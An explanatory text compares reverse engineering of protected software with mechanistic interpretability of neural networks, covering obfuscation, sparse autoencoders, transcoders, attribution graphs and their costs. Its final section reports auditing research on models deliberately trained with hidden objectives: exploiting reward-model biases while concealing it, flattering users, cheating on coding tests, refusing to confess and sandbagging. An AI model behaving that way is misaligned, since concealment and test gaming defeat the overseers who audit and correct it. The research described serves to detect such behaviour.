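Another common trick is the opaque predicate, a condition whose result the obfuscator knows but the analyst has to work out. For any whole number x, the product x × (x + 1) is even, because one of two neighbouring numbers always is. An obfuscator can add a test for whether the product is odd and fill the branch that never runs with a page of plausible but meaningless code. An analyst may waste an hour reading it, but an automatic tool with this rule built in can delete the branch at once, so the predicate's resilience is low. Its stealth isn't great either, because multiplying neighbouring numbers would look out of place in,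 for example, a program that calculates postage.

Mariano Ceccato and colleagues compared these two methods in five controlled experiments published in 2014. Students at four universities tried to understand or attack the decompiled client programs of two Java network applications. Renaming prevented more successful attacks than opaque predicates did, although it is a much simpler technique. Cyclomatic complexity would not predict this result, because it rises with every opaque predicate but is unaffected by renaming. However, the participants were students working on short tasks, and professionals with better tools might find either method easier to overcome.

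Names also help language models, but they help stronger models less. Removing the symbols from SRE-Bench's unprotected binaries lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall.

Compiler optimisation and static linking made almost no difference to the four strongest models. Static linking copies library code into the binary, so the analyst has to separate it from the program's own code. Spence and colleagues consider optimisation and static linking the main obstacles for human analysts, but they had no people attempt the benchmark, so the comparison rests on general experience.

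Stronger protection usually starts with packing. A packer compresses or encrypts the program's instructions and adds a small loader that restores them at launch. A disassembler shows the loader and data that looks random. Analysts traditionally run the program, wait until the loader has finished, and copy the restored instructions from memory.

SRE-Bench's protection suite, which the researchers wrote themselves, makes analysis harder. In some versions, it decrypts each page of code only when the program reaches it and encrypts it again once the page is idle, so a copy of the memory contains only a small part of the program. The suite also uses measurements that are affected by a debugger as part of the decryption key. With a debugger attached, the key is wrong and the program fails later, with no sign of which measurement was responsible. This is harder to disable than a check that simply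 stops the program when it detects a debugger, which an analyst can usually remove by changing one instruction.

Virtualisation goes further by translating part of the program into an invented instruction set, for a processor that doesn't exist, and adding an interpreter to run it. A decompiler can show how the interpreter works but not what the translated code does. The analyst first has to work out the instruction set, which can change from one build to the next. SRE-Bench's suite virtualises the loader, which controls how the keys are calculated and when decryption happens.

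None of these methods offers the kind of proof that cryptographic obfuscation aims for. The processor must eventually receive the real instructions, and the suite's designers acknowledge that an analyst who controls the machine can observe them. They aimed instead to make analysis harder, and for most models they succeeded. With the compiler settings held constant, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 points to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points.

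The cost per point was higher on protected binaries even where scores did not change. Astra's rose from $2.15 on unprotected binaries to $3.18 on protected ones, a factor of about 1.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from $6.52 to $22.39. For the weaker models that scored any points on protected binaries, the cost per point rose by a factor of 9 to 35, though some of these ratios are based on only a few points.

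The designers also had the protected program display notices that politely asked AI agents not to reverse-engineer it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised in a single step that the notices did nothing. In one version, the code that displayed the notices helped an agent find the part of the program it was looking for.

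## Recovering a network's computation from its weights

An analyst with an open-weight model can skip the first stages of binary analysis. The file lists each block of weights with its name and size, the published architecture specifies how to combine them, and there is normally nothing to unpack or decrypt. But she still has billions of numbers and nothing that reads like code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe, in terms people can follow, what a trained network computes with those numbers.

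### The analogy with a binary

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares this work with reverse engineering software. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, calls it "quite a deep analogy" and sets it out in a table. These are its main pairs:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
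| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Feature, represented by one neuron or by a direction across several |

A neuron here is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Its output is one activation.

Reading a network's weights might reveal how it behaves on every input, including the ones nobody can test. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, far too many to test. A network that classifies such pictures may have only a few thousand weights, and they determine its answer for every picture. A program's code likewise determines its output for every input, and is far smaller than the set of possible inputs.

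A single weight means less than a single instruction. The instruction `imul` multiplies in every program, but a weight of 0.3 only shows how strongly one activation affects another, which is uninformative until somebody knows what the two activations represent. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes an image classifier in which researchers had worked this out. A neuron that responds to cars has strong connections from a window detector in the upper part of its view and a wheel detector in the lower part. Because the researchers knew what these neurons detect, they could read the weights as a rough definition of a car.

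A network's architecture corresponds closely to a processor and is simpler in some ways. Most networks perform the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input, so an analyst does not have to follow indirect jumps or work out where each instruction begins. But because there are no branches, the analyst cannot trace a decision, such as refusing a loan, back to one.

A program's memory and a network's activations are both easy to record during a run, and both are divided into units, which are bytes in memory and neurons in a network. Processors work on whole bytes, so a byte usually holds one thing. Many layers of a network apply a function to each neuron separately, and Olah argues that this encourages features to line up with neurons. His group found curve-detecting neurons in every image model it examined, but many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to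 several unrelated things.

The analogy is weakest for variables. In software, the inputs usually arrive in a standard format, which helps an analyst guess what happens to them. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes a program that opens image files. If the code that handles the files calls a block full of floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere, the block is very likely decompressing the image. Nobody chose a standard format for a network's internal representations of things like French or a debt, so the analyst has to discover the format as well as the contents.

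The table also leaves out the source code. Training turns a goal directly into weights, and as Olah put it, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". This removes one of the reverse engineer's best tools, which Yona recommends: thinking like the programmer and asking how a reasonable person would have written the feature. That approach can mislead with a network. For example, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

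Without the source, there is also no original to check an answer against. Some researchers therefore prefer a comparison with biology. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Jack Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath liken AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms emerged without anybody programming them.

Tools may account for some of the difference in difficulty. A reverse engineer with nearly seven years in the field, commenting on Nanda's notes, wrote that manual analysis of binaries is feasible only because decades of work have automated so much of it. A tool may spend hours on a large binary before a person starts reading. The equivalent tools for networks are much newer. Anthropic, for example, released an open-source library for tracing circuits in 2025. It is hard to tell how much improving these tools would help. Olah guessed in 2023 that any interesting network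 is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, though he added that he knew little about reverse-engineering ordinary software.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce superposition in small networks with artificial features.

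Suppose a network with two neurons must represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about money, and whether it contains a date. Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activations, 120 degrees from the other two. The network adds the directions of the features that are present.

| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading: French | Reading: money | Reading: date |
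|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and money | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Money and date | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. For a French text, the reading for French is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for money is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. A function called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the false reading for money. Elhage and colleagues write the whole calculation as

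h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x lists the true features, h the neurons' activations and x′ the readings. The columns of W are the directions, and b is a constant, which is zero in this example.

When the text has one feature, the network's readings are exact. When it has two, the network still identifies the right ones but reads each at half strength. When it has all three, their directions cancel out, and the network reads the text as having none of them.

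Neither neuron works as a variable. Neuron B, for example, is 0 for a text in French, for one that is about money and contains a date, and for one with no features. Programmers also sometimes pack several yes-or-no values into one byte, but each value keeps its own bit, so an analyst can separate them exactly.

This arrangement is useful if the features are rare. Suppose each occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. If the network used one neuron only for French and the other only for money, it would fail to represent the date in 100 texts out of 10,000. In one of the experiments, a network had only two dimensions to represent five features. After training, it represented only the two most important features when the features were common, but all five when they were rare enough.

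Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Superposition would explain why so few neurons in language models have a single clear meaning, but that alone doesn't prove that superposition is the cause.

### Splitting activations into features

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: taking the object apart, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. If neurons are the wrong parts to divide a network into, researchers first have to find better ones.

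A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It learns a long list of directions, and for each set of activations it selects a few whose weighted sum comes close to the original. In a simple version, training minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

where λ is a number the researcher chooses. Suppose the two neurons are at −0.5 and 0.87. If the list includes the direction for money, one feature with a strength of 1 reproduces them. Directions along the two neurons' own axes would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. The penalty therefore favours a list that includes the money direction, without anybody telling the autoencoder about money.

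The penalty also introduces a small error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the strength of the money feature is 0.95 instead of 1. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that levels off for strong features, which reduces this error.

They also use transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons called MLPs, which process each position separately. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what an MLP does to its input. An autoencoder can show that the money feature is active after an MLP. Analysts can also see which earlier features activated it if they use a transcoder, because the transcoder replaces the MLP's own calculation with one made of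 features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The simplest way to score a transcoder is by its reconstruction error in each layer. But small errors can build up over many layers, so researchers also replace every MLP with its transcoder at once and compare the final outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this with all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. On 512 prompts, the altered model's images were qualitatively the same as the original's, though not identical.

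The results are weaker for language models. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, which would be a poor result for a decompiler. They had excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

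The next step is to work out what each feature represents. Researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and the outputs it makes more likely, then give it a label. Olah compares pictures of what activates a neuron to variable names, which suggest a meaning but don't prove it. Labels can be wrong, as the names "width" and "height" were for the function that calculated an order's total. A feature labelled "money" might also respond weakly to river banks, and a researcher who only looked at the strongest cases wouldn't notice. Labels also tend to leave out what the strength of a feature's activation means, even if the network uses that strength to store a quantity.

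### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues show how features work together by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Because the transcoders are too inaccurate alone, they add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

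With attention frozen, the effects of features on each other simply add up:

contribution = strength of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a second feature contributes 0.6 to it. If a third feature contributes 0.5 and the reconstruction error contributes −0.1, the second feature receives a total of 1.0.

In one of their examples, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter, and these activate a feature for writing "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. The graph shows what information moved between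 positions, but not why.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine nodes out of ten, which reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so a person still has to group the features and decide which paths matter.

The reconstruction errors appear in the graph as separate nodes. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, so they measure how much of the graph depends on them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports two scores. Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from errors. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that travels along error-free paths. The best method in that comparison scored 0.90 for completeness but 0.62 for replacement. This gap is unsurprising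 because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence came from errors at every step, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, would be free of them after five steps.

### Testing an explanation

The graph's exact match with the original model is little evidence that the graph is right, because the added corrections guarantee the match and because two systems can produce the same output in different ways. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt that the corrections came from.

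Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system computes. Researchers test it by changing something inside the original network and checking whether the effects match the explanation's predictions. If the graph for the acronym is right, suppressing the features for Digital should make the D less likely and affect the other letters less. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such tests were generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

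Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by disabling everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by disabling only the circuit. The results depend on how they disable each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 could disrupt the network only because the later layers have never received such a value. Freezing it at its average of 10 avoids this, but could hide that the behaviour needs a constant value of about 10 from that neuron.

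A stricter method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a circuit only detects whether a quotation mark is single or double, its activations from one text with a double quotation mark should work just as well in any other text with one.

### Networks with a known answer

Since trained networks have no source code, some researchers test interpretability methods on networks built from known programs. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that does this. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and turns it into weights. A good interpretability method should recover the program from those weights.

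In a later project, a researcher trained a transformer on about 550,000 generated programs to translate Tracr's weights back into RASP. The translation did the same thing as the original program in 73% of cases, although the text was identical in only 26%. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, because most are zero, the rest form regular patterns, and there is no superposition. The translator was also about a thousand times as large as the networks it could translate.

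Language models can now write networks of this kind. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the code of a simple version of the computer game Breakout, and it wrote the weights of a network that plays the game well. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated these weights into Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

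Astra did much worse on networks that had learned to play by training. In one version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes from the weights but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. Goworek and colleagues point out that a simple heat map of the first layer's weights also shows the holes. The map doesn't show how the player hits a mole.

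Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, had more success with small transformers that had learned ordinary programming exercises. They first translate the whole network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if layer normalisation, one of the network's operations, is close enough to linear. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. They then remove the parts that make little difference to the output, which leaves three lines that compare how often each character occurs.

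Another of their programs copies a text in which no symbol appears twice. It labels each position with the symbol before it, then finds the position whose label is the symbol it has just written. To copy K, Q, B, it writes K first. Q has the label K, so it writes Q next, and then B, which has the label Q. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the method recovered it automatically.

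Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it gave exactly the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on texts shorter than 50 symbols, then tested them on texts of up to 150. The method recovered programs for all eight exercises on which a network could handle the longer texts, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by fixed rules) on which a network could do the same. It failed for every network that could not handle the longer texts.

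The researchers suggest that the other networks rely on collections of shortcuts, so there is no short program to find. This is plausible, but a failed search can't prove it. The method failed with a network that handles brackets nested up to 3 levels deep because that network's normalisation was not close enough to linear. A short program very likely exists for that depth too, since the method succeeded with the networks for 2, 4 and 12 levels.

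### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can train a network whose neurons are easier to interpret, instead of searching for clean features in an ordinary one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

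The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

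Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. If the same two brackets are among 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the model can be expected to write only one by mistake.

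The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. These results are good evidence for the explanation because it predicted errors that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The circuits are also not completely separate. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

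*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

To apply the approach to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the existing model became much more likely to write the other type. They call these results preliminary.

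### Objections to feature-based explanations

Critics of sparse autoencoders and transcoders object that the features may depend on the method as much as on the network. Changing λ or lengthening the list of directions may split a single feature for dogs into one for each breed. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose. Olah has no definition of a feature that satisfies him, but he thinks of one as something like a basic unit of the network's computation.

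Defenders can reply that decompilers make choices too, since many different C programs compile to the same instructions, and that an explanation should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the network. This is reasonable for practical purposes. If two lists of features both correctly predict what will happen when someone suppresses the money feature, an auditor may not care which list is the true one. But the test can't settle that question, and there is no source code to check the lists against.

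The unexplained errors are more worrying for an auditor. Attribution graphs show where these errors are, much as a traditional decompiler leaves a placeholder for a field it can't identify, but the errors may not be random. A transcoder learns to reproduce activations on typical text, so a feature that becomes active only on a secret phrase may affect the loss too little for the transcoder to learn it. In that case, a score of 0.9 would give no assurance about the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

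A third problem is that an attribution graph explains only one prompt. Researchers would like to read the connections between features directly, without choosing a prompt, but superposition makes this difficult. In the example with two neurons, each of the three features has a useful connection of 1 to its own reading and connections of −0.5 to the other two readings. These negative connections are by-products of the overlap between the features' directions. A list of all the connections therefore contains three useful ones and six by-products. In a graph for a French text, the by-products from money and dates disappear because those features are inactive.

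Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products interference weights and say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. Ameisen and colleagues still used the direct connections to explain how a model adds small numbers. Huang and colleagues' programs also apply to a range of inputs, though only in small networks trained for a single task.

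Analysts often don't need a complete account of a network's computation, just as they often don't need one for a compiled program. To find the code that checks a serial number, a reverse engineer might enter a wrong number and pause the program when the error message appears. An attribution graph can similarly help explain a single answer from a language model. It is much less useful for establishing that the model will never leak a password, because a prompt that nobody thought to trace may cause the leak.

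## What it costs to understand a neural network

Explaining a single answer from a language model takes a researcher hours, even with a trained list of features and good software for exploring them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours per prompt, "even on prompts with only tens of words". Published estimates of this effort are rare, and most come from the people who developed the method.

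### Hours for one prompt

The estimate comes from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers could read and alter every weight and activation. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling the whole fact from memory or by first identifying the state as Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate features for writing "Austin", and there is also a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead. The model then completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

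Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this share hard to measure precisely. Their published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If "a few hours" means three, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each useful explanation takes about 12 hours. The true figure may be lower, since researchers can probably recognise some failures early.

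Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer back to the option marked B, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention layers. Another prompt, written in scrambled words and odd capitals, asked for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. A security auditor would be especially interested in prompts like that one.

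The checks also support a claim that one feature activates the next better than they support a long chain of such claims. When Ameisen and colleagues disabled one feature and measured the effect on another, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph had predicted. In a separate test, the predicted effects of a change were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew over the following layers.

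The researchers spend much of their time sorting features into groups with related meanings, such as all those for Texas. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimated that this takes one to two hours per graph, and used GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model, to do it instead. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature makes more or less likely. Then it groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups that aren't useful. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585.

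Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups, 81% to 93% with the automatic ones, and 22% with random ones. When it had to pick out texts instead of features, it did about equally well with the human and automatic groups.

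This test shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but not that each group does what its label suggests. A second test came closer to showing that. The researchers wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each with a known state or country as the middle step. The method found a group for that step in 97 of them, and suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely. However, place names are about the easiest thing for a label to capture. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to recover the structure that earlier researchers had found.

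Automated annotation costs so little that researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing the prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues used a language model to annotate 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, which would have taken a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. At $0.05 per graph, the annotation would cost about $50. Another language model rated the graphs, and the researchers read the ten most promising and found two interesting. In one, the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. The researchers treat such findings as hypotheses, which take additional work to test.

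### Computing, storage and labels

These figures exclude the cost of training the transcoder that supplies the features. Ameisen and colleagues estimated this for two of Google's open-weight models, using their preferred cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later MLP. For Gemma 2 2B, which has over two billion weights, training a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. For Gemma 2 9B, training one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger.

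The transcoders are also much larger than the models they explain. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, so the size follows roughly from the estimates:

weights = total operations ÷ (6 × training tokens)

For the smaller model, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or about 63 billion weights. For the larger one, it gives 6.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁹), or about 383 billion. That is more than 20 times the number of weights in the smaller model and about 40 times the number in the larger one. At two bytes per weight, the transcoders would take up about 127 gigabytes for the smaller model and about 767 gigabytes for the larger one.

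A decompiler such as Ghidra works on any program for a processor it supports, whereas a transcoder is made for one model. Once someone has trained it, though, anyone can use it on any number of prompts. Patel and colleagues used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a free collection published by Google DeepMind, so they did not have to train their own. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. For a model without a public collection, the estimates above are probably too low, since they cover one successful run and none of the experiments needed to find good settings.

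Labelling all the features can cost more than finding them. Annotating the 585-feature graph cost about a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, labelling 2 million features would cost about $2,000, roughly three times as much as training the transcoder. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need more than 16 years of full-time work.

Spending more time on each feature doesn't guarantee correct labels. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features for addition by reading example texts. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover this mistake by trying every pair of numbers. They expected much worse problems with features for refusing requests, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

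Researchers can avoid training a transcoder by using the model's own neurons, although many of these are polysemantic. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of tracing a circuit this way, using a language model to describe the circuit and check the descriptions. Patel and colleagues also tried their grouping method on neurons.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

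All of this work starts from a chosen prompt. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned a hidden harmful behaviour may not know which prompts would reveal it.

In an experiment reported in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score its answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams of human auditors looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

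The experiment can't show how much access to the weights helped, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data. That data included documents describing the biases, and a team that found those documents could learn a great deal about the objective by reading them, without analysing the weights. The experiment is still often cited as evidence for the value of internal access.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, allows a better comparison, with many models and an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. They trained two of the four on conversations that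 demonstrate the behaviour and two on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, one in each pair more strongly than the other.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It wrote 25,000 tokens of investigation and then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each audited model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. Human auditors could not have done this many runs, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

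| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer somebody else began, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to weights or activations, but they need more control than many chat services allow, such as the ability to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. In all three, another language model generated a varied set of prompts and ran them together. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat.

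Tools that use a model's internals helped on only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the models with the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

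The results suggest that the training data mattered at least as much as the tools. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but was much less useful on the others. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will often write similar documents when it continues raw text, so the agent can learn from the training data without access to it. Having the model write the user's next message worked similarly for the model that favours Anthropic's staff. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then asked the same questions while posing as an employee of a different company. A harmful behaviour that arose by accident would have no documents describing it, so these tools might be much less effective at finding it.

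However, AuditBench may underestimate internal tools, because the agent often failed to use what they found. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Models steered for honesty also admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. A stronger agent might have avoided both mistakes.

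Tools that use a model's internals also helped in some cases. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that don't use internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work that is more favourable to internal access. Julian Minder and colleagues had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only used prompts. The comparison requires the original model, and fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces. In an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors with black-box access could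 not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Cheaper partial answers

The quickest method is to ask the model how it reached its answer, which takes seconds but is unreliable. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. In its circuits, however, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model had probably learned its explanation from people's descriptions of how they add. Asking questions that elicit a behaviour is more useful than asking about it. In AuditBench, chat alone reliably exposed a few models, such as those that flatter users.

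If an analyst already knows what to look for, a linear probe is often enough. This is a classifier that multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. To detect harmful requests, for example, the analyst records the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then fits the weights so that the harmful ones score higher. A probe for Gemma 2 2B has only about 2,300 weights, one for each activation that passes from one layer to the next, and a laptop can fit them in moments once the activations are recorded.

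The main work in training a probe is collecting good examples. If all the harmful requests in the training set are rude, the probe may learn to detect rudeness rather than harm. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes find correlations rather than causes, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain some information but not that the model uses it.

Comparison with probes is an important test of feature-based methods, which require far more resources. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent than probes trained directly on the activations, including on kinds of requests that were not in the training set. The team then deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders. Later that year, it said it would focus on problems where progress can be measured on practical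 tasks and try simple methods first. Ameisen and colleagues also list poor classification performance among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

This is a strong argument against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that an analyst can already name and illustrate. It applies less to searching for something unknown, such as a hidden objective, because nobody can collect examples of the objective before guessing what it is. An auditor doing that kind of search needs a method that suggests possibilities, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents one that requires fairly few resources.

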